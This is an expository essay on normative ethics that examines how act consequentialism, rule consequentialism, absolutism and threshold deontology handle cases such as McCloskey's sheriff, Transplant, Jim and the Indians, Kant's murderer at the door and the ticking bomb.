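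So on act consequentialist grounds, the surgeon should leave the young man alone in anything like a real hospital. The same calculation protects the sheriff's victim much less. If the riots would kill 300 people, framing one man saves 299 − pL lives on balance. If discovery would cause 1,000 deaths (L), that is a gain unless the chance of discovery (p) is almost 30 per cent. Smart suggested that a loss of respect for the law could be far worse than hundreds of painful deaths. But if the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, discovery would have to cause nearly 30,000 deaths to make framing the man the worse choice, which is perhaps possible in a large country but hard to believe in a small town.

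McCloskey can change the story so that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will ever find out. Then p is practically zero, pL becomes negligible, and framing the man has the better outcome. Smart accepted that a critic can always strengthen the case until this happens. Williams added that people ask for remarkably little evidence of remote bad effects when those effects support the respectable answer.

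A better reply is that the sheriff should distrust his own judgment, because people who think they have found the rare case where an atrocity would do more good than harm are nearly always wrong. Suppose that framing somebody really is the right choice in one emergency in a thousand, and that officials judge each emergency correctly 99 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 emergencies, 100 are genuine exceptions, and the officials recognise 99 of them. They also misjudge 1 per cent of the other 99,900, or 999 emergencies. An official who concludes that he must frame someone is therefore wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though he judges 99 per cent of all emergencies correctly.

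Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, replies, roughly, that an agent in such a case is probably not warranted in thinking that his typically disastrous act will be the exception that turns out well. Smart had said much the same about tyrants who kill people for the sake of a future utopia. He granted that if killing tens of millions were the only way to save hundreds of millions from something worse, it would be right, just as a commander may sacrifice a patrol to save a company. But he thought that nobody can predict the future on that scale, so it would be mad to sacrifice the present in a big way for it, and that the killing would also brutalize those who ordered it and carried it out.

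This is a strong reason to distrust any official who says he has found an exception, even a sincere one. But it depends on the official's ignorance. If we stipulate that the sheriff is not mistaken and has good grounds for his confidence, the reply no longer applies. Chappell accepts this, and says that if there is a reliable guarantee against the long-term harm, the act may be morally acceptable.

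The remaining reply is that the sheriff should frame the man, however wrong it feels. McCloskey wrote that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" to say this. Smart mildly objected to the word. He wasn't happy about it, and he hoped that such a case would never be more than a logical possibility. But he thought that consistency required him to endorse the verdict, and that the alternative, leaving hundreds of people to die painfully, was also hard to accept.

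Smart also offered an explanation for the horror people feel. A man who could bring himself to execute an innocent person would be dangerous, because he has selfish impulses as well as benevolent ones and might one day be just as ruthless for a bad reason. So a utilitarian might prefer to live among people too squeamish to do the right thing in McCloskey's case, and to be squeamish himself. Our disgust at the sheriff could then be a sound response to his character, even if his act was right.

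Sprigge (1965) defended plain act utilitarianism against McCloskey along similar lines. He thought that the examples lose much of their force because they are fanciful, and that a theory which never clashed with ordinary moral feeling would be useless for criticizing it. The second point is generally sound. Utilitarians have often been ahead of the moral opinion of their day, which they could not have been if they had deferred to it. But this shows only that a clash with ordinary moral feeling does not always refute a theory, and McCloskey could agree with that.

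Stipulating the harms away does not weaken this reply, because anyone who gives it already accepts the result. Whether it succeeds depends on how far we should trust our feeling about the sheriff, which may come from habits that suit normal situations but mislead us in strange ones. Smart preferred to test particular feelings against the general principle of benevolence, but he admitted that his approval of the principle might be a product of his upbringing too. He was sometimes drawn to the opposite method, testing general principles against particular feelings, and thought that perhaps no ethical system could satisfy all our attitudes.

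### Jim and George

Williams thought a debate about verdicts was too narrow. He asked whether we could accept the utilitarian way of looking at a choice, even when we accept its answer, and he gave two examples.

George is a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another man, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

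Jim is a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one himself. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept.

A utilitarian will conclude that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and will find both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer about George was wrong. He thought the answer about Jim was probably right, but not obvious.

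He objected to the doctrine he called *negative responsibility*, which holds that if I am ever responsible for anything, I am just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about myself. Act consequentialists must accept this doctrine, because their ranking of outcomes takes no account of who produces them. If Jim refuses, twenty people die, and it makes no difference to the sum that Pedro is the one who decides to shoot them.

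Williams admitted that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would have been lying if he had told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Williams based his case on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's, because he found the difference between acting and refraining too unclear to rely on heavily.

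Some projects are more than tastes, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the things his life is about. A utilitarian calculation counts it as one satisfaction among many, to be outweighed whenever other people's plans change the totals. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to step aside from his deepest convictions whenever that happens. Doing so would alienate him from his own actions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

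Utilitarians sometimes answer that Jim's refusal would be self-indulgent, since he would be keeping his hands clean while nineteen more people die. Williams took the charge seriously but thought that it begged the question. Jim's revulsion expresses his belief that killing the man would be wrong. If Jim comes to regard it merely as an unpleasant experience, he has already adopted the utilitarian point of view, from which it weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives. Williams seems right about this. Jim may respond to the charge by asking himself whether he really believes that shooting the man is wrong, but the charge can't settle whether he does.

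The distinction between criterion and procedure gives the consequentialist a better answer. Act consequentialism doesn't require George to think of his convictions as just one more consequence to weigh. Smart thought there were excellent utilitarian reasons to cultivate strong and spontaneous feelings, and the world is probably better for having people who can't bring themselves to work on nerve gas. A consequentialist can therefore admire George for refusing, and want more people like him. But if the case is as Williams described it, act consequentialism still implies that George is wrong to refuse, and Williams thought he was right to.

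There is also probably nothing wrong with letting other people's projects settle what we ought to do. A doctor has to work through the night because somebody else chose to drive drunk, and nobody thinks that this attacks her integrity. Deep commitment cannot be enough to excuse people from a moral demand either, because the captain may be deeply committed to his government. If Williams answers that George is only declining to take part in something, while the captain is killing people, then his argument depends on a moral difference between the two projects rather than on integrity alone.

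Jim's case is also a poor model for the sheriff's. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and before the victim is chosen, the offer raises each prisoner's chance of survival from zero to 95 per cent. That is why the prisoners beg him to accept. The sheriff's victim was in no danger until the sheriff thought of using him. Someone can agree with the utilitarian about Jim because the offer leaves no prisoner worse off, and still condemn the sheriff.

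### Foot's tyrant

Foot described a more general worry about making our duties depend on what other people will do. Suppose a tyrant threatens to torture five men unless we torture one. If only the outcome matters, we seem to have a duty to obey him. A mad murderer who always keeps his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent citizen by threatening to kill two others. Bad men could then get us to do almost anything by threatening to do something worse.

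Act consequentialists have some good practical replies, one of which is that the tyrant may not keep his word. Let q be the probability that he spares the five if we obey, and suppose that he will certainly torture them if we refuse. Obeying then leads to 1 + 5(1 − q) victims on average, while refusing leads to five. So obeying is better only if q is above 20 per cent, and a tyrant who tortures people to make a point may not be that reliable.

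Another reason to refuse is that giving in invites more threats. Suppose refusing once would end the threats, while giving in would bring n further demands, each with one victim. Giving in then leads to 1 + n victims and refusing leads to five, so we should refuse if we expect more than four further demands. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms give the same reason. Being known as someone who will not give in also helps, because then there is no point in making the threat.

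These replies fail under Foot's conditions. The murderer in her example keeps his promises, so q is 1. If we add that he will never threaten anyone again and that nobody else will hear of the bargain, refusing him protects no one later. A consistent act consequentialist must then kill the citizen. The consequentialist can say that the murderer has no special power over him, since a flood or a disease can also force a terrible choice on people, and that it would be strange to save fewer lives just because the danger comes from a person. His opponent can reply that the murderer, unlike a flood, is asking him to kill on his behalf.

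## Judging rules by outcomes and acts by rules

McCloskey's sheriff, Foot's murderer and the surgeon in Transplant all pose the same problem for act consequentialists. In each case, one killing would by stipulation do more good than harm, so act consequentialism requires it. Rule consequentialists can accept the stipulation and still forbid the killing, because they choose rules by their outcomes and judge acts by those rules.

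The Irish philosopher George Berkeley was arguably the first to hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). He wrote in 1712 that we should frame moral rules for the good of mankind but simply follow them when we act.

### Choosing the code

The theory has two steps. Imagine that nearly everyone accepted a certain set of rules, or *code*, and estimate how good the outcome would be. Do the same for other codes. The one with the best expected outcome is the *ideal code*. Then, to find out whether a particular act is right, check whether the ideal code allows it:

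**Act a is right if and only if C\* allows a, where C\* is the code whose general acceptance has the highest expected value.**

This formula doesn't include the outcome of the act itself, so the sheriff can act wrongly by framing the man even if he is certain that it would save hundreds of lives.

Brad Hooker defends the best-known modern version of rule-consequentialism. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code whose widespread *internalization* would produce the greatest expected value. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022) quotes a fuller version, which specifies internalization "by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" and gives some priority to the well-being of the worst off.

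Internalizing a rule means letting it shape one's motives and habits, not just memorizing it. Early rule consequentialists ranked codes by what would happen if people complied with them, but accepting a rule also has effects apart from compliance. If a rule forbade parents to take a special interest in their own children, many would be distressed before anyone had acted on it.

The burden of teaching a code also affects which code is best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code A would have a value of n once people accepted it, and a more demanding code B would have a value of n + 5. If we subtract 1 for the burden of getting people to internalize A and 7 for B, then A is better, by n − 1 to n − 2. Hooker counts only the burden of teaching new generations. Otherwise, the difficulty of getting sexists to give up their old rules would count against a code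 that treats women as equals.

Hooker specifies acceptance by an "overwhelming majority" because some people will always reject the code. If everyone accepted and followed it, there would be no point in teaching rules about punishment, and a code without those rules would be useless in the real world. He suggests a figure of about 90 per cent but admits that he can't show why it should be 90 rather than 89 or 91.

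He expects the ideal code to forbid attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It would also require people to look after their own children and friends, and to do good for others up to a limit, since a rule demanding endless sacrifice for strangers would be very hard to teach. The person who spends $100 on new shoes may therefore be doing nothing wrong. So the theory yields constraints, special obligations and permissions to do less than the best, which are the main things non-consequentialists wanted to add to act consequentialism.

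The code also includes a rule that one must prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. How bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster depends on which rule one would have to break to prevent it. Woollard shows that a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, and if it always counted, anyone would be allowed to cut off one person's legs to save another's life.

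### Rawls and telishment

The American philosopher John Rawls had used a similar idea to defend utilitarianism against E. F. Carritt's charge that it would approve of punishing the innocent. Carritt imagined that a very cruel crime had become common and that nobody could catch the criminals. Hanging an innocent man whom everyone believed guilty would then deter them just as well as hanging a guilty one.

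Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity defined by rules, such as a game or a trial. Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail. The father will answer that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father will say that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge has to justify a punishment in the first way, by what the accused did. Only a legislator, who decides whether to have the institution of punishment, should argue from its effects on society.

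Rawls asks who is supposed to hang Carritt's innocent man, and by what authority. He imagines an institution called *telishment*, in which senior judges, after consulting the head of the police, the justice minister and some legislators, may have an innocent man condemned if they think it would serve society and there is a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with. Nobody could easily check whether the judges were abusing this power. People would not know whether a convicted man had been punished or telished, or whether to feel sorry for him. They would also worry that it might happen to them. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which gives people a reason to avoid certain acts. Telishment would be like a system in which prices change at random and customers learn them only after agreeing to buy.

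This objection works much better against telishment than the usual worry about discovery does against McCloskey's sheriff. McCloskey can stipulate that nobody will find out what the sheriff did, but a practice, as Rawls defines it, has publicly known rules. Everyone would know that the officials had this power, even if nobody found out when they used it. A sheriff might also be lucky once, but the institution would have fallible officials make the decision again and again for decades, and even officials who judge nearly every emergency correctly will usually be wrong when they conclude that they have to frame someone.

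Rawls says only that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely", and he is right to be cautious, because his argument depends on how people would react. He also compares an official who weighs up the general good to a batter who asks for four strikes instead of three because it would be best on this occasion. But the batter has misunderstood the game, while the sheriff understands punishment and is faking it. Rawls himself notes that deliberately "punishing" the innocent always involves fraud, and the definition of punishment can't explain why it would be wrong to commit that fraud to save hundreds of people.

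His treatment of promises is more convincing. He considers a son who makes a promise to his dying father that nobody else knows about, which is much like Smart's story of the gold and the jockey club. If the practice of promising let people break their word whenever that would do more good, nobody could ask for or give such a promise, and people often want to. So there are good utilitarian reasons for a practice that doesn't allow that excuse.

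In a footnote, Rawls adds that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. A surgeon can kill a patient whether or not any practice exists, so Rawls's argument does not apply to Transplant. Hooker's argument applies to it because his code can include rules about any kind of act.

### Hare's two levels

The philosopher R. M. Hare wanted firm rules too, but he kept act consequentialism as the standard of what is right. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of thought. At the *intuitive* level, we follow principles that we mostly learned as children, such as not killing and not lying. At the *critical* level, we compare outcomes with full information and no bias. We need critical thinking to choose which principles to teach and to decide what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no selfishness who could think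 critically all the time, but he thought humans who tried to do the same would make too many mistakes.

Hare's view develops the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. He put more weight on rules than Smart did, because he thought a good upbringing should make people deeply reluctant to break them. A well-brought-up sheriff would find framing someone repugnant and would refuse. Hare thought that readers who share the sheriff's horror are using principles suited to ordinary life, so their reaction proves little about a case invented to be unlike it. Thomas Nagel reported, not very sympathetically, in the London Review of Books that Hare regarded philosophers who rely on such reactions as "intuitionists" who think on only one level.

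If McCloskey's facts hold, though, Hare must agree with Smart that framing the man would be the right act. Hooker thinks this split between the best way of deciding and the right act causes trouble even in small matters. Suppose you left work early yesterday and your boss asks whether you did. Nobody saw you, and the truth will only annoy her. The best decision procedure includes a rule against lying, so you tell the truth, but act consequentialism implies that you acted wrongly. Most act consequentialists also think we should blame people only when blaming them does good. They could therefore have reason to blame someone who followed the best decision procedure and even did the right act. Hooker concedes that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive.

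The part about lying is easier to accept than Hooker suggests, since a sensible way of deciding, like a policy of buying index funds, will sometimes miss the best result. His point about blame is harder to answer, since we usually blame people for doing something wrong.

### Does the theory collapse?

Many philosophers from the 1960s to the 1990s thought that rule consequentialism would turn out to be equivalent to act consequentialism. Suppose somebody could do more good by breaking the rule "don't steal" on one occasion. A code with an exception for that occasion would seem to be better. The same goes for every other occasion and every other rule, so the ideal code would forbid exactly the acts that act consequentialists forbid. David Lyons developed this kind of argument at length in a 1965 book, and Smart had already given a short version. If "do whatever has the best outcome" is one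 of the rules, it will conflict with another rule whenever following that rule would have a worse outcome, and some rule utilitarians held that we should settle conflicts by comparing outcomes.

The argument works if we rank codes by what would happen if people complied with them perfectly. Hooker instead ranks them by what would happen if people internalized them, and on that ranking exceptions have drawbacks. Someone who wants to steal will easily persuade himself that one of the exceptions applies, his neighbours will know this, and children will find the code hard to learn.

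In Transplant, the harm from people knowing about a rule could outweigh the lives it saves. Suppose that the code let surgeons take a patient's organs whenever they could do it secretly and save five people. If this happened a hundred times a year, it would save 400 lives on balance. But everyone would have grown up with the rule and would know that surgeons accepted it. If a million people a year needed hospital treatment to stay alive, and one in a thousand stayed at home out of fear and died, 1,000 people would die. The rule would then cause a net loss of 600 lives a year, even if nobody ever discovered any of the operations.

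Critics say that if the theory does not collapse, it is incoherent, because it forbids the act with the best outcome even though its purpose is to make outcomes good. Hooker replies that the theory has no such purpose. In his view it consists of two claims, that we should choose rules by their consequences and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. He argues for it on the ground that it explains our ordinary moral convictions better than other theories do, by tracing them to one impartial principle, and not from the premise that we should do as much good as possible. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, agrees that this defeats the most common forms of the objection, but thinks that one form survives, though it is not fatal to the theory.

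This reply requires Hooker to give up Foot's "rather simple thought" that it can't be right to choose a worse state of affairs over a better one. That thought is probably the main reason people become consequentialists. Without it, his theory depends on how well it fits our convictions about cases, which is also how many non-consequentialists defend their theories.

### Rule worship

Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey a rule when we know that breaking it would do more good. He imagined a nautical almanack that gave sailors their correct position in 99 per cent of cases, and a long calculation that was always right. A sailor without time for the calculation should trust the almanack. But if he had done the calculation and was sure of it, he would be foolish to follow the almanack when the two disagreed.

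Rule consequentialists usually answer that the ideal code requires us to prevent disasters, so nobody has to let a city burn to keep a promise. This deals with the worst cases, but Smart's complaint was about any avoidable misery. Richard Arneson asked why, if it is wrong to follow the rules when this leads to disaster, it is all right to follow them when this leads to a near disaster.

Woollard discusses an example by Leonard Kahn in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. But if we reduce the number of Londoners one at a time, it seems we must eventually reach a number too small to justify the lie. Woollard thinks that one tortured Londoner would be enough to justify a lie, but the puzzle returns if John has to cut off Harriet's finger instead. She doubts that the ideal code would set an exact threshold, because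 people would find it very hard to internalize the belief that one victim more or less makes a huge moral difference. She counts this vagueness in the theory's favour, since ordinary morality is vague here too.

This is a fair account of why the code has no sharp boundary, but it doesn't fully answer Smart, who asks why someone certain of the facts should care what it would be best for people in general to internalize. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, makes a similar complaint, that we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what the theory requires. Suppose the ideal code contains a burdensome rule for protecting the environment, and almost nobody follows it. Following it alone would burden you and achieve nothing. Derek Parfit replied that the ideal code would also contain a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. That answers this example but not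 the desert-island promise, because breaking that promise would help the hospital's patients.

### The wrong reason, and the three cases

Many non-consequentialists accept the theory's verdict on Transplant but reject its explanation. In the calculation above, the rule against taking organs was justified because one person in a thousand would otherwise have avoided hospitals. If only one in 10,000 had done so, 100 people would have died as a result, and letting surgeons kill would have saved a net 300 lives a year. Yet the young man would have had the same complaint, that the surgeon cut him up after he had refused. That complaint doesn't seem to depend on how nervous other patients are.

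A rule consequentialist can say that a surgeon who has internalized the rule will refuse because the operation would kill the man, without thinking about hospital attendance. This describes her motives well, but the objection is about what makes the killing wrong, which rule consequentialists still explain by the rule's effects on everyone. Hooker could add that people are fearful, biased and slow to learn complicated codes, and are likely to stay that way. So the rule is secure in practice, but only because of facts about people that could have been different.

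Of the three basic cases, the theory handles Transplant and Tram Driver well. Patients can protect themselves from a murderous surgeon by staying away from hospitals, which is why allowing the operation would do so much harm. Track workers have no similar reason to stay away from work, because a rule that drivers should steer towards the smaller group makes each of them safer. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so the rule against killing does not require him to stay on course.

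In Judge and Rioters, the ideal code would almost certainly forbid judges to frame people. A rule that let them do so to appease a mob would have the problems of telishment and would also encourage mobs to take hostages. But the disaster clause might apply if enough lives were at stake. Five probably aren't enough, since the clause requires far more to be at stake to justify killing someone than to justify breaking a promise. The theory is unclear on whether the hundreds of lives in McCloskey's version would be enough.

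Rule consequentialists justify rules by their good ends, then use the rules to decide which means are allowed. They attach no basic importance to whether a death is a means or a side effect. If the ideal code forbids killing people for their organs or framing someone to calm a riot, the reason is that accepting those prohibitions makes things go better. A general ban on using people as means would belong in the code only if teaching it did more good than teaching simpler rules.

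## Prohibitions without exceptions, and constraints that yield to high stakes

Rule consequentialists forbid the surgeon to kill because a code that allowed it would make things worse, and Hooker's code also lets people break its rules to prevent a disaster. Absolutists reject both this justification and the exception for disasters. *Absolutism* is the view that some constraints hold whatever is at stake, so the judge may not frame an innocent man to save five hostages, or even five million. Many non-consequentialists find this too strict and accept *threshold deontology*, the view that constraints hold until breaking them would prevent a great enough harm.

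### Kant on lying to a murderer

The most notorious absolutist verdict is Kant's, that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. In 1797 Benjamin Constant complained that a "German philosopher" considered such a lie a crime. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant took the remark to be about him and defended the verdict in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

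Kant was writing only about statements that a person cannot avoid making. Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that Kant does not recommend silence because the pursuer forces the householder to say yes or no by threatening to kill him too. The example was much older than Kant, and an anonymous Kantian had already argued that the householder must lie.

Kant first rejects the idea of a right to the truth, because truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He admits that the lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thinks it wrongs mankind, since a liar does what he can to destroy trust in people's statements, on which all contracts depend.

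He then considers who would be to blame if things went wrong. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks we could justly accuse the householder of causing the death, because neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had told the truth. If the householder tells the truth and the murderer finds his victim, Kant calls the harm an accident for which the householder is not answerable.

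The argument about contracts is poor. Timmermann calls it "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Nobody relies on what a man says at sword-point, and a promise made under threat generally isn't binding, so lying to a murderer does not undermine contracts. In his ethical writings of the 1790s, Kant gives a different reason not to lie, which is that a liar corrupts himself. That may be true of many lies, but it is hard to see why a man should avoid corrupting himself with this lie at the cost of his friend's life.

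Kant's argument about blame matters more, because every absolutist needs a similar argument. If the householder is as responsible for the death he foresees as for the lie he tells, he does something terrible whether he lies or tells the truth. Kant avoids this by denying that the death is the householder's deed. Few readers accept this when the householder has just told a murderer where to look, but absolutists have more convincing examples.

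### Anscombe against Truman's degree

In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, a Catholic who taught philosophy there, opposed it in Convocation, the university's assembly, on 1 May, but lost. Berkman (2026) reports in *How Elizabeth Anscombe’s protest changed the course of moral philosophy* that the local paper put the protest on its front page.

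Anscombe's main premise in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956) is that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. She uses "innocent" to mean "not harming", regardless of personal guilt. An army may therefore attack conscripts who never wanted to fight, but not a farmer whose wheat feeds the troops. A soldier who surrenders becomes innocent in this sense, so killing him is murder.

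Anscombe expected opponents to ask whether she would still refuse to do evil that good may come if she had to choose between boiling one baby and letting a disaster befall a thousand people, or a million. She also granted that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But she thought an invasion was the alternative only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender and ignored Japan's attempts to negotiate. An act consequentialist could make the same criticism. The disagreement is over what Truman should have done if there had been no other way to save those lives, and Anscombe thought the bombing would still have been murder.

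Two years later, Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, extended the attack to every well-known English moral philosopher since Sidgwick. They all left it open that killing the innocent might be right if enough were at stake, and she called such views "consequentialism". She used the word more broadly than philosophers do now. Although W. D. Ross denied that rightness depends only on outcomes, she counted him as a consequentialist because he thought that the national interest could sometimes outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent man. In today's terms, she was attacking threshold deontologists as well.

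Anscombe accepts that outcomes can affect what is just. Taking someone's machine without asking is normally unjust, but it may not be if blowing up the machine would divert a flood. She calls other acts *intrinsically* unjust, and her main example is getting a court to punish a man for something he is known not to have done. Whatever the consequences, that is still what the court has done, and she thinks anyone who denies that it is unjust is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means. A just person will therefore not even weigh such an act against its benefits. She wrote that someone who thinks, in advance, that it is open to question whether to rule out such an act "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him.

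Hooker complained that this begs the question. *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2004) replies that Anscombe was openly declining to argue, not arguing badly. That is a fair defence, but someone who honestly wonders whether the sheriff should frame one man to save hundreds of people is still owed a reason. Anscombe partly agreed, since she thought that philosophers could not yet explain what justice is or why a person needs it, and that the idea of a moral prohibition had come from belief in a divine lawgiver. In *War and Murder* (1961) she tells Catholics to work out what is for the best only within the limits of God's commandments, knowing that the future is in his power. A believer thus has a reason to trust that obedience will not turn out to be a mistake, but an absolutist without that belief needs some other reason.

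When Anscombe read her 1958 paper aloud, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. She replied that people who make such threats are unlikely to keep a bargain, and that the example assumes only two options. The government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. But as Teichmann (2018) points out in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, if nobody can know the possibilities in advance, nobody can know that a trick will be available. Anscombe's other worry about such examples, which is more persuasive, is that people who never face the imagined emergency may get used to the idea of doing something terrible, and then approve of similar acts in far less desperate circumstances.

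### Rules that one can always obey

Absolute rules must not conflict, because someone who cannot avoid breaking one of two rules has to choose between them. Suppose an absolute rule forbade doing anything that one foresees will lead to an innocent person's death. The tram driver would break it whether he turned or stayed on course, so he could only ask which breach was less bad, and the rule would no longer be absolute.

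Anscombe's solution was to confine the prohibitions to what people intend, either as an end or as a means. If we are as answerable for what we foresee as for what we intend, she wrote in *War and Murder*, the prohibitions "will break down". Suppose an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked. If refusing would make me his murderer, I can only weigh up evils. If the prohibition covers only intended killing, I can obey it by refusing, however many deaths I foresee. People can usually obey a whole list of such prohibitions at once by doing none of the things on it.

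Her 1958 paper gives a more ordinary case. A man is responsible for supporting a child, and it would be bad of him to withdraw that support on purpose. He must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end the support. If he is as responsible for what he foresees as for what he intends, he must compare the disgraceful act with abandoning the child, and may well conclude that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil. Anscombe thought he should go to prison, since he is not responsible for the bad consequences of acting well. Kant said something similar about the truthful householder, though it is easier to accept here.

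The restriction to intended acts depends on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that one may not intend. Anscombe denied that people can choose their intentions by what they tell themselves. A bomber who destroys a city to end a war cannot call the deaths of its inhabitants accidental, because killing them is his means. But she accepted that an attack on a munitions factory can kill civilians without being murder, if the attackers are as careful as they can be.

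The absolute prohibition on murder is hard to apply without weighing outcomes. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, draws on Anscombe's unpublished papers to show that she saw the problem. If "murder" meant wrongful killing, everyone would agree that murder is always wrong, and nobody could use the word to show that a particular killing was wrong. She therefore needed to say what murder is without first deciding which killings are justified. Yet if an attack on a small target kills a vast number of civilians, many people call it murder because the deaths were out of proportion. So even if an absolutist never weighs the outcomes of an intended killing, she must still weigh them when the deaths are side effects.

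It is also doubtful that a person can always obey every rule. Someone who must answer yes or no may have to choose between lying and betraying a fugitive, and Anscombe thought both were sins. She considered it obvious that he should lie rather than betray an unjustly persecuted person, but thought that someone good enough might have found a way to do neither. Teichmann replies that he may lack the time or cleverness to find one, and that such a lack is not a moral fault. Absolutists could avoid such conflicts by keeping the list of absolute prohibitions short, and the exceptionless rule against lying, which Kant defended, looks like the first one to remove.

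The legal philosopher John Finnis defends absolute prohibitions on different grounds, drawn from the natural-law tradition that goes back to Aquinas. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he lists several basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, and argues that there is no common scale on which to measure them. He therefore thinks the instruction to bring about the greatest total good makes no sense. He holds that reason requires us never to choose to act directly against a basic good, as we would by intentionally killing an innocent person. In a later book, he, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez applied this principle to nuclear deterrence. They argued that threatening to destroy cities involves an intention to kill innocent people, and that the West should therefore give up the threat even if the Soviet Union did not.

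Finnis's argument gives non-believers a reason to be absolutists. But it is much more plausible that friendship and knowledge cannot be measured on a common scale than that one death and a million deaths cannot, and most of the hard cases for absolutism are choices between a few deaths and many.

### Duties that can be outweighed

Ross rejected rules without exceptions but kept the idea that an act can be wrong for reasons other than its outcome. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he argued that we have several basic *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, not injuring people and doing good. Each counts for or against an act, and when they conflict we must judge which is weightiest in the circumstances. In one of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Act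 consequentialists must favour breaking it. Ross thought one extra unit plainly did not justify breaking the promise, though a much greater good might.

Ross applied the same reasoning to punishing the innocent. He thought we have a duty to respect the rights of people who have respected the rights of others, but that the survival of a whole nation might outweigh this duty. Anscombe considered this a surrender. Ross's theory still differs from act consequentialism, since it implies that a judge who frames a man to save five hostages does wrong.

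Thomas Nagel wrote *War and Massacre* (1972) during the Vietnam War to explain why people feel that some methods of warfare are wrong even when they would save lives. He says that absolutists are concerned with what they themselves do, while utilitarians are concerned with what will happen. An absolutist must not commit murder, but is not required to prevent it at all costs. Nagel found absolute rules compelling but not always decisive. Cook's thesis defending thresholds, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), quotes him as saying that we should keep to these rules unless the case for breaking them is overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain.

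Robert Nozick, who thought that individual rights strictly limit what anyone may do for the general good, left the matter open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He said he hoped largely to avoid the question whether people may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe. Michael Moore does answer it. According to Cook, he compares a constraint to a dam. The water behind it can rise a long way without any effect, but at some height it spills over. His view amounts to this rule:

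**Harming one person to save n others is permissible only if n ≥ T.**

If the threshold T for killing is 1,000 lives, the surgeon may not operate to save five patients, and McCloskey's sheriff may not frame a man to save 300 people. The sheriff may frame him if the riots would otherwise kill 10,000. The rule uses "only if" because other conditions also apply, such as having no gentler way to save the people at risk.

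Nagel pointed out that a constraint with a threshold differs from a consequentialism that counts murder as especially bad. Let the threshold T be fifty, as in his example, and compare the constraint with a theory that counts one murder as equal to fifty accidental deaths. On that theory, someone may commit a murder to prevent another murder and a broken arm, since one murder is less bad than a murder plus a broken arm. The theory also requires us to prevent one murder rather than forty-nine fatal accidents. A threshold deontologist can reject both conclusions. She refuses to commit the murder because only one life is at stake, and she can save the forty-nine because the constraint is on killing people herself.

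### The ticking bomb and dirty hands

The best-known test for absolutism is the ticking bomb. In Alexander and Moore's version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nuclear device is hidden, and ten, a thousand or a million people will die unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist must refuse even to save a million people, and many people think this is enough to refute absolutism.

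An absolutist can reply that doing right sometimes has tragic results. Kant endorsed the saying "let justice be done, though the world perish". A threshold deontologist thinks the answer depends on how many people the act would save, so torture might be wrong to save two people and permissible to save a thousand. Moore sets the threshold for torturing innocent people so high that he thinks almost none, and perhaps none, of the decisions Israeli security interrogators really face would reach it. His view is therefore nearly as strict in practice as Anscombe's, which partly answers her worry that imagined emergencies will make people careless about real ones.

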